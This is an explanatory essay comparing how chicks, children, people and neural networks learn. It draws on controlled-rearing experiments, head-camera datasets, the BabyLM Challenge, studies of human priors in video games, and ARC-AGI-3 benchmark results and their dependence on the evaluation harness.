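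The contrast with the blurred photographs makes sense if early experience does lasting harm only when it leaves out or distorts something the learner needs later. Blur hides fine detail, but a first language shares words, grammar and topics with the second. Learning alone therefore seems less likely to explain a critical period for second languages than one for vision. If people do have a critical period for second languages, falling plasticity is a more likely explanation, and an inherited schedule could cause that fall. But a large model may also have room for two languages that would compete in a brain, and the evidence that people have such a period is mixed.

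Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, examined the internal activity of a small model that learned English and then German or Finnish. One version used elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to the weights most important for English. Activity for German and Finnish differed more in the second of the model's two main layers than in the first. This exploratory study used 20 test sentences per language and compared only internal activity, so its results can't establish whether protecting English slowed learning of the second language.

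### When less plasticity helps and when it hurts

A learner can need less data if it becomes less plastic over time, as happens when a critical period closes. Suppose a learner estimates an average from noisy observations, moving its estimate a fraction η of the way toward each new one. If η is always 10%, the estimate never becomes more accurate than the plain average of 19 observations, because the latest noise keeps disturbing it. If η is 1/n at the nth observation, the estimate is the plain average of all observations so far, so its accuracy keeps improving beyond that limit.

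The falling rate slows learning if the world changes. After 1,000 observations, a learner with this rate needs another 1,000 to move halfway to a new average, while a learner with a constant rate of 10% needs only seven. Selection should therefore favour falling rates only for things that stay the same during an animal's life, which agrees with the models of sensitive periods in changing environments. This argument is the best theoretical reason to think that a schedule in L could make animals more sample-efficient. It depends on the learner knowing roughly how stable its world is, which a genome could have come to encode over many generations.

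Networks can also become less able to learn, with no benefit in return. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually get worse at learning new ones, until they do no better than a network with a single layer of weights. They called this loss of plasticity. Over the series, many units stopped responding to anything, the weights grew large, and the remaining units became more alike. Continually resetting a few little-used units to random values during training preserved the ability to learn.

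Loss of plasticity is different from a critical period. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that critical periods in deep linear networks arise when researchers introduce a defect in one half of the network and the other half compensates. Loss of plasticity needs no defect and affects the whole network. A network that has lost its plasticity has trouble with any new task, whereas a person can still learn to drive at 40, after the critical period for vision has ended.

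An animal that learns throughout its life faces the same danger, so evolution may have supplied machinery that keeps the brain able to learn, in addition to the brakes that protect what it has learned. That machinery would be especially valuable in a long-lived species, but it would be hard to detect in experiments on infants, because a learner without it might do just as well at first. Sutton's plan for agents that learn continually from their own experience depends on finding an artificial equivalent. The language models discussed earlier rarely face the problem in ordinary use, because developers freeze their weights before people use them.

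## Networks given the experience of a chick or a child

A child and an image classifier learn from different data and in different ways, so either difference could explain a gap in skill between them. Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by training a generic network on the input a young animal received and giving both the same test.

If the network succeeds, the input contains enough information for the skill, and we no longer need inherited knowledge to explain how the animal acquired it, though the animal might still have inherited some. Engineers chose the network's layout and training method, so success weakens the case for w0 but is little evidence against A or L. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the right starting weights, layout or learning rule, or the recording may leave out something the animal could sense or do.

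### One object in a white box

Chicks can walk and feed themselves on their first day, so researchers can raise them without a parent and control everything they see. Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see early in life and trying to stay near it. Researchers can therefore tell which object a chick recognises by where it chooses to stand.

Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual shape about 8 centimetres long, which rocked through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, the screens showed this object alongside an unfamiliar one, and cameras recorded which one the chick stayed near. The familiar object appeared either from the angle the chick knew or from one of 11 new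 angles. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was more similar, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before than the familiar object was.

The chicks scored 79% when they saw the object from the familiar angle and 69% from new angles, according to *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021). Guessing would give 50%.

Wood's laboratory then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, where a virtual agent moved around and recorded small images. Lee and colleagues trained networks on these images without labels, using 10,000 for each of the four conditions in which chicks had grown up. One method, SimCLR, makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to respond similarly to both and differently to other images. The researchers then froze the network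 and used labels to train one extra layer to tell the two objects apart.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to more networks and training methods. They trained the extra layer on 11 viewing angles and tested it on the twelfth. Convolutional networks with 18 layers scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, depending on the training method. Comparing networks of other sizes showed how much of the score came from the layout and how much from learning.

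| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, trained to link successive images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, trained with SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, trained with SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Layout and learning substituted for each other in this test. A deep convolutional network gained little from experience because most of its score already came from its layout, while a shallow one started near chance and caught up by learning. The table also shows a weakness of the test. The untrained 34-layer network scored higher than the chicks did from new angles, so much of its score must have come from the labelled layer.

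A chick never receives labels and doesn't see the second object until the test, so Pandey and colleagues also ran a version without labels. They trained a decoder to rebuild pictures of the familiar object from the frozen network's output. With the convolutional network and three of four transformers, the decoder then rebuilt the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. However, the difference was small. The test statistic for the convolutional network implies a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors follow bell curves, a random picture of the familiar object would have a smaller error than one of the unfamiliar object only about 57% of the time. A chick watches the screens for 20 minutes in each trial, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the chick's 69%, but it is much less impressive than the scores with labels.

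### Whether transformers need more data than chicks

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. Unlike a convolutional network, it doesn't assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, so many researchers think it needs far more data. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested this by training transformers on 80,000 images from the virtual chamber to respond similarly to images less than a third of a second apart. All but the smallest did at least as well as the chicks on the test with labels. Convolutional networks trained in the same way did 7.3% better, perhaps because of their built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels.

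How this compares with a chick's experience depends on whether we count different images or total presentations. Pandey and colleagues assume that a brain learns from about ten images a second, so a newborn that sleeps half the time gets about 430,000 images in its first day and about 3 million in its first week. The transformers saw far fewer different images but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. By that count they needed two to three times as much experience as the chicks. A chick facing one rocking object also sees much the same views repeatedly, so neither count is clearly right, but both are far from the thousandfold gaps that people often quote.

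The comparison also doesn't show how much experience a chick needs. Each chick spent a week with its object but might have done as well after an hour. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* reports that chicks can learn to recognise an object from new angles after seeing only three images of it. To compare sample efficiency, researchers would need a learning curve for chicks as well as for networks.

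Across the 12 viewing angles, the networks that learned from successive images mostly did well and badly at the same angles as the chicks. Some angles may be harder for any learner, so cases where learners' results differ are more informative. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes chicks that grew up with line drawings instead of solid objects and stayed at chance after more than 100 hours of experience. According to *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, transformers trained on line drawings also failed, while convolutional networks succeeded. A convolutional layout may therefore give a learner more help than a chick's brain does.

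These results changed the laboratory's view. In 2013, Wood concluded that newborn brains have built-in machinery for recognising objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, now think that newborn brains need only a general ability to learn from how images follow one another in time. In the scheme's terms, this view places the inheritance in L rather than w0.

But their simulations also helped the networks by keeping the object in view. The virtual agent kept its gaze on the object as it crossed the chamber, and Lee and colleagues had earlier deleted every image in which no object appeared. A real chick has to look at the object on its own, and it does so because it inherits a tendency to imprint. The networks were given the results of that tendency, so the experiments show that a general learner can succeed if something else directs its gaze.

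The chicks may have had a head start too, since spontaneous activity in the retina could have trained their brains before they hatched. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves. Early layers came to distinguish lines by their angle, while later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and their units responded to larger parts of the image. None of this happened when the researchers shuffled the order of the images.

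Pandey and colleagues go too far in concluding that we don't need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. Genes would still have to provide the waves, a brain with successive layers, and a learning rule that links images close together in time. The study also didn't test whether transformers trained on waves learn faster in the chick's chamber, so we can't tell from it how much time the waves save.

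### When the learner has to act

Most of these networks learned passively from images in a fixed order, while a chick moves around and chooses what to look at. An experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) suggests that this difference matters. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except during sessions in which one kitten walked around a drum and its movements carried the other in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but afterwards only the kittens that had walked used their sight normally to guide their movements.

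Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, gave networks virtual bodies and let them move through the copy of the chamber for a million steps. The agents learned by reinforcement, with an internal reward for seeing something new. All the chicks in the original experiment imprinted, but only 37% of the 312 agents did. When tested from new angles, 87% of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen in training.

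The reward may explain much of the imprinting failure, because rewarding novelty draws an agent towards unfamiliar things, while imprinting draws a chick towards a familiar one. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, instead rewarded agents according to how large the object appeared in their view, and every agent with the basic network imprinted. The two studies differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that imprinting depends on an inherited training signal, which is part of L.

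The new reward didn't give the agents the chicks' other abilities. In this experiment, the object always appeared on the same background during training and on new backgrounds in the test. The chicks still recognised the object, but none of the agents did, because they had learned the object and its background as one thing. The difference could come from any part of the scheme. The chicks might inherit circuits that separate moving things from their surroundings (w0), or a better layout than the agents' simple networks (A). The training signal could again be the problem (L), since an agent could collect its reward without separating the object from the background.

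Passive networks that did well with a layer trained on labels also had an easier task than these agents, which had to use what they saw to decide where to go.

Object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when something hides it, is hard to explain in chicks as the result of learning. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks that spent their first four days with one virtual object and never saw anything hide it. When it later disappeared behind one of two screens, all but one of the chicks spent more time near the correct screen. A forum post, *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, describes a second experiment in which other chicks saw thousands of events that violated object permanence and none that obeyed it. They still behaved as if hidden objects continue to exist.

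A general learner that adapts to whatever it sees should have learned the opposite rule from the second experiment. The chicks did have one source of evidence for the normal rule, because an object a chick saw before turning its head was presumably still there when it turned back. Something still made them give that experience more weight than thousands of contrary examples. They may have inherited the expectation itself, or a tendency to treat their own movements differently from events in the world. Training a network on the images these chicks saw, including the effects of turning, would help to separate the two explanations.

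Samantha Wood, who works on the same project, has recently given bodies a larger role. The abstract of her talk *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence* (2026) proposes that perception and thinking can emerge from general-purpose networks in bodies that evolution has adapted to particular tasks. The scheme of w0, A and L has no symbol for the body, although where the eyes sit and how the head moves determine what a brain gets to learn from.

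### A child's view of the world

For the SAYCam recordings, three children, known as S, A and Y, wore head cameras from 6 to 31 months of age, usually for an hour or two a week. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), by Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake, the recordings total about 500 hours, with 221 from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day is awake for over 8,000 hours in those 25 months, so a network trained on S's recordings gets less than 3% of what S saw.

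Orhan and Lake trained larger networks on these videos in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023). The networks learned without labels. They were then tested by comparing their frozen responses directly or by adding a single trained layer. On average, the best networks trained on about 200 hours of video from one child reached roughly 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They also grouped objects into broad categories and roughly located them in a picture. The results were similar for all three children. When filling in the hidden part of an object, the networks got its outline and colour about right but did poorly on detail.

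These results weaken the claim that children need inherited knowledge of objects to form visual categories. Even the networks' generic layouts gave them some help, because they combine small features into larger ones and process an object in much the same way wherever it appears. The recordings also start at six months of age, but infants' brains already distinguish some categories at two months. The results therefore show that a toddler's experience is enough to learn from, but not that a few weeks of an infant's experience would be.

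Changing the training schedule can help a network learn more from the same kind of footage. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, networks that were trained on infants' head-camera videos under limits modelled on infant vision recognised objects and judged depth better than networks trained in the standard way.

Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues (2024) trained a network on words as well as images. They used 61 hours of video from S, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old, which covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. The video gave them some 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, mostly from parents. The network learned to respond similarly to a frame and the words spoken at the time, and differently to frames and words that didn't go together. In the test, it received a single word, such as "ball", and had to pick the right picture out of four. It was right 61.6% of the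 time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions, scored 66.7% on the same test.

The test used frames from the same child's home, which suited the network. With pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, its score fell to about 35%. Many researchers have proposed that children need special assumptions to learn words, such as that a new word names a whole object. The network learned some word meanings without these assumptions, but it was given written transcripts, whereas a child first has to find the words in a stream of sound. The network also did not have to use the words, and it learned mostly the names of common things.

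Head-camera videos capture some of the child's active role in learning, which researchers fear they leave out. Child S decided where to look and what to pick up, so the network learned from the child's choices. But those choices suited what S knew at the time, and the network may have needed to see something else. A forehead camera also doesn't show exactly where the eyes are pointing.

### How many words a child hears

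Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. Deep Paper's *The Data Gap*, a summary of later research, estimates that a ten-year-old has heard 10 to 100 million words. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English.

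| Estimate of a child's input | Words heard by age ten | Llama 3's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Paper, low estimate | 10 million | About 1.1 million |
| Grimmer's 20,000 words a day | 73 million | About 150,000 |
| Deep Paper, high estimate | 100 million | About 110,000 |
| 12 million words a year, the rate in the "foundation model" paper on infancy | 120 million | About 90,000 |

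Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which would make each multiple 2.4 times larger.

*Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, calculates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. But all these figures compare how much each learner receives, which may be far more than it needs. To find out how much text a model needs to learn a child's grammar, researchers have to train it on as many words as a child receives.

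### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge does this as a competition, with a cap of 100 million words. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, set up three tracks. Two supplied text chosen to resemble what children hear and read, 10 million words in one and 100 million in the other. The third limited only the amount of text, so entrants could choose their own and add other material such as images. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, let entrants in the second round build their own datasets within the same limits.

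The tests cover grammar, understanding and general language tasks. In a typical grammar test, a model is given two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and passes if it assigns that one the higher probability. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on more than 30 entries to the first round. The winning entries were based on LTG-BERT, a small transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and did better overall than models trained on trillions of words. The best entry, ELC-BERT, let each layer learn how much to draw on every earlier layer. Many entrants instead arranged the text from easy to hard, and most of them gained little. Rohde and Plaut likewise failed to reproduce the benefit of starting small.

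GPT-BERT, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, won the second round. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) found that the best entries changed the text, the training goal and the architecture, and that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation. A model can evidently make up for a lack of words by training longer on the words it has, and the same may be true of children. None of the entries in the track for models that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

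In the scheme's terms, the two winning designs improved A and L. The competition resembles an outer loop, because entrants try many designs and copy the ones that score well. Layouts and training goals are passed on but weights are not, since every model must start afresh. The results therefore fit the architecture and meta-learning comparisons better than the pretraining one, but they can't be evidence against pretraining, because the rules exclude it.

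The gap between these models and people is now fairly small on grammar but still large on everyday knowledge, such as what happens to a dropped object. On tests of that knowledge, even the best models trained on 100 million words do only a little better than guessing. Children don't learn such facts mainly from words, so the low scores may reflect the models' lack of a body more than a poor learning rule.

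A model can also match a child's score without learning as a child does. Children make characteristic mistakes on the way to adult grammar, and a good model of their learning should make them too. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes a failed attempt to produce these mistakes by limiting both the architecture and the training text of GPT-2, an early language model.

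### What the recordings and transcripts leave out

Frank lists three possible reasons why children need so few words. They may already have concepts to attach words to, they can connect words with what they see and feel, and they learn in conversation with people who respond to them. Only the concepts could be the inherited knowledge that the pretraining comparison describes, and children could instead learn even those from a year of looking at the world.

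The quality of the speech that children hear is another possible explanation for how efficiently they learn language. Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Frank (2024) tested it by training models on 29 million words of speech to children, and on the same amount of other text. Speech to children was no better as training data, and presenting it in order of the child's age made no difference. They concluded that children probably have a much more efficient learning algorithm. This is some of the most direct evidence for L in language, although it relies on the assumption that if speech to children has no advantage for a transformer, it has none for a child either.

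The other senses supply a great deal of data. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, in which the two optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models. By this count children are not short of data, but successive moments of vision are very similar, so most of those bytes add little. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight isn't essential for learning language. These children still have touch, hearing and movement, so it remains unclear whether some contact with the physical world is.

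The benefit of conversation is harder to estimate. Children learn better from someone who responds to them, perhaps because they pay more attention, but a language model already uses every word it receives. If attention is the main benefit, it would explain why some speech helps children more than other speech, but not why a model needs more words than a child. Conversation would help a model more if it let the learner find gaps in its knowledge. A child who calls a cow a dog may hear the right word a second later, whereas a model trained on a fixed text gets the same next sentence whatever mistakes it makes.

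The third BabyLM round, in 2025, made it possible to test this idea by adding a track in which a model could learn from a teacher model's responses. The teacher was trained on far more text than parents ever read, so some of that text reaches the learner indirectly. A fairer version would limit the teacher to the kinds of correction that parents give and count every word of its replies toward the 100-million-word limit.

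## New skills: people against deployed AI systems

Chicks and infants mostly learn things that their ancestors also had to learn. Adults can learn skills that no ancestor needed, such as programming, and researchers can compare people learning these skills with deployed AI systems.

Ilya Sutskever bases his objection to the pretraining comparison on recent skills. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that evolution may have helped people a great deal with sight, hearing and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but can already see very well before starting. Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough for driving at the age of five, though he had spent most of his time in his parents' house. Mathematics and programming are too recent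 for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He argues that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, the reason is probably a better general method of learning rather than a complicated prior.

People would also have to inherit a better method, which would place evolution's contribution in L or A rather than w0. Sutskever's main example is the value function, which belongs to L. It is a running estimate of how well things are going, and it lets a learner correct itself before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can feel the car drifting without a teacher. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. He suggests that emotions shape the human value function and that evolution built them in. He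 says a system can learn without a value function, only more slowly, so his claim is about sample efficiency.

One remembered case is weak evidence. Sutskever would not describe the learning principle he has in mind, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical post, criticizes him for giving neither evidence nor details. Sutskever also allows for another explanation, that neurons do more computation than researchers think.

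### How new the new skills are

Recent skills may depend on old abilities. Reading depends on sight and language, mathematics may draw on an old sense of space and quantity, and programming may draw on the ability to plan a series of actions. This weakens Sutskever's argument but does not refute it, because a prior that helps with reading, algebra and code must be very general, and such a prior is hard to distinguish from a good way of learning.

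People may also learn these skills more slowly than the argument assumes. A pupil who has four hours of mathematics a week, 40 weeks a year, for 12 years gets 1,920 hours, enough for about 38,000 problems at three minutes each. Sutskever imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100, and expects the second to have the better career. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said such people have the "it" factor. Years of schooling could be a large part of that factor.

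Culture also changes skills to suit the learners. People invented algebra and programming languages for other people to use, and notations that learners found too hard were unlikely to survive. For example, many programming languages borrow English words and organise data into "objects". A new skill can therefore fit human priors closely. Researchers can test how much this matters by keeping a task's structure and removing the features that make it familiar.

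### Games without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this with a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. The researchers made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same layout and shortest solution. They gave each version to 120 new players, who knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

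| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 | – |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 | – |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door and other objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
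| As in the row with disguised empty space, but no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

General assumptions mattered more than specific knowledge. Players lost less time when they couldn't recognise a key than when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire this knowledge in roughly the order of its importance in the game. Babies have a basic notion of objects at about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Skills that appear early may be inherited or learned, so the order doesn't show how much evolution supplied.

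Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The agent, which had an internal reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million with either. In further tests, masking objects or their meaning made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers think this is because its convolutional layout builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing anywhere on the screen. Part of A therefore played the same role for the agent as a visual prior does for people.

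These figures allow a rough estimate of how much human efficiency depends on visual priors. People were about 1,300 times more efficient than the agent on the normal small game, and masking every visual cue in the larger game made them about 11 times slower. If both numbers applied to one game, people would still be about 120 times more efficient without the cues. A better learning method could explain the remaining advantage, as Sutskever believes, but the players also still knew about gravity, arrow keys and what games are like. Many people gave up on the fully masked version, so the true slowdown may be larger.

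*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) found that familiar objects made no clear difference in Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes while avoiding animals. People scored 356 points on average in their first attempt, and 417 when the researchers blurred the birds and fish, a difference well within chance. Knowing what a bird is doesn't help much, because birds in this game push the player around, which players would not expect. In the other study, players could work out the goal from the key and door. Information about the rules did help in Frostbite. Players who first read the manual scored 1,848, and players who first watched someone else play for a minute and a half scored 1,144.

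The same study compared human learning curves on four Atari games with those of DDQN, a standard reinforcement-learning system. On three of the games, people took no more than 15 minutes to match a professional tester who had practiced for two hours. On all four, they needed a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN reached after 115 hours. The comparison is unfair, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge, because people start with a working visual system and DDQN has to learn to process images. In 2021 a newer system, EfficientZero, reached typical human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play.

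*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) investigates what could close the gap by giving a program, EMPA, some of the assumptions people seem to use. EMPA assumes that the world consists of objects of various kinds, that contact between them has consequences, and that games have goals. It writes candidate descriptions of the rules, keeps those that fit what has happened, and explores by bringing together objects it hasn't yet seen touch. In a comparison with 300 people on 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, while DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67.

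A restricted set of possible rules makes this speed possible. With ten kinds of object, EMPA can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. Picking out one takes about 125 bits, which a few hundred well-chosen actions can supply. But the researchers wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses for its descriptions, and EMPA receives a list of objects instead of a picture. It therefore shows that the right priors are enough for fast learning on these games, but not how a child or a network could acquire them. EMPA also failed on many games when it explored at random, so its method of gathering evidence, which belongs to L, mattered as well as its assumptions.

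In 2025, researchers continuing this work still thought that people learn and plan in fundamentally different ways from both reinforcement-learning systems and large pretrained models (*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*). A large test of this view followed in 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, hoped to make the first formal comparison of human and machine learning efficiency, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, released in March 2026, as a collection of small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players can use up to five keys, undo a move and select a cell, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures, and assumed only that players understand objects, simple geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals. These assumptions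 are close to the priors that Dubey and colleagues masked.

The score measures how many actions a player needs. For each level, h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A game's score is the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has five levels and the baseline for each is 10 actions. A system that finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions gets level scores of 1, 0.25 and 0.06. Its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.06) / 15, or about 11%, although it finished more than half the levels. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

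The foundation tested ten members of the public on each game and calculated the baseline from the median among those who finished a level. It kept a game if at least two of the ten completed it, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

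| Date | System | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hidden games, standard harness | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official result, standard harness | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games, standard harness | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games, OpenAI's memory settings | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden games, standard harness | 62.7% |
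| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden games, harness with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. In July OpenAI noticed that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes about 4,000 characters, so the model could see at most about 40 past pictures. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest messages with a summary. The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

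Astra's two scores differ for the same reason. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with this harness and 99.9% with a second one that also let the model keep its hidden reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports wrongly compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain in less than two months.

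Astra also did better than people on the number of actions used, the measure that the foundation had expected to separate them. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the computation for its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

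Smaller systems are far behind. The foundation's competition for open systems uses a different set of hidden games, limits each run to nine hours and allows no internet access, which excludes models that run on a company's servers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 in this competition and argues that its system struggles more with perceiving the grid than with planning. This doesn't seem to be true of the largest models. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built using other games, so it could read the grid. With the same harness, its score on another game stayed at 0%.

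### What the rise shows about learning from few examples

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a trained network can learn the rules of a small unfamiliar world from no more experience than a person needs. Critics who believed that networks always need thousands of times more practice were wrong about the inner loop, at least for short games. EMPA's designers hand-coded the right way of describing a game, whereas Astra, according to ARC Prize, wrote its own compact notes on where the objects were, what they did and which moves should follow. *Schema* (2026) describes another system that works out the rules of the public games as programs, but its designers built it to do so.

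Astra's training supplied these abilities, and the score doesn't count training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. If its training text was similar in scale to that of other large models, Astra had read many thousands of times as many words as a child hears. Its efficiency on a new game is therefore like that of an animal, which seems to learn quickly in its lifetime if we leave out the outer loop of evolution. This test doesn't show whether machines can learn as people do from a similar total amount of experience.

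We also can't be sure how new the games were to Astra. The foundation suspects that earlier models had trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its previous tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the right codes for the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although the instructions never gave them. The designers therefore made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones. There is no evidence that Astra trained on similar games, but if it did, its score would reflect broad practice more than quick learning. Animals' own quick learning might come from similarly broad practice, since outer loops with more varied tasks produce more general learners.

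Even a fair result would not show whether Astra gained general knowledge, such as how objects behave, or a better way to work out rules. Dubey's approach could separate the two. Researchers could rearrange the cells of every grid in the same random way, which would keep the rules the same but make objects invisible. People would probably slow down greatly. If Astra slowed down as much, it would depend on priors like theirs, and if it hardly slowed down, it would have a more general method.

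In his 2025 interview, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Astra's result counts against the broadest version of that claim. But the typical successful tester spent about eight minutes on a game, and ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals. Sutskever's examples, such as research and programming jobs, take months to learn and have no predefined rules to discover. ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

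### In-context learning as the counterpart of lifetime learning

Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Astra's play fits this comparison well. Its weights stayed fixed while it worked out the rules of the games, used them and improved from level to level, much as an animal learns while its genome stays the same.

The learning takes place in the network's activity, as in the recurrent networks described earlier. In *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described research in which networks were given pairs of numbers lying on a line and had to predict the next one. The researchers found signs that the layers were doing something like gradient descent, and they could also set a network's weights by hand so that it did this.

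Suppose, for example, that the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network represents the slope of the line as a number that starts at 0. If each layer adds 0.1 times the sum of x · (y − slope · x) over the pairs, the slope becomes 1 after one layer, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, approaching the correct value of 2. Its predictions for x = 3 after these layers would be 3, 4.5 and 5.25. The network learns the line without changing its weights. Karpathy stresses that nobody knows whether large models generally learn this way.

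The comparison fails over longer periods, because what a model learns in context isn't saved in its weights. Karpathy likens the context to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago. People can move information from working memory into long-term memory, but a model can do the equivalent only through further training.

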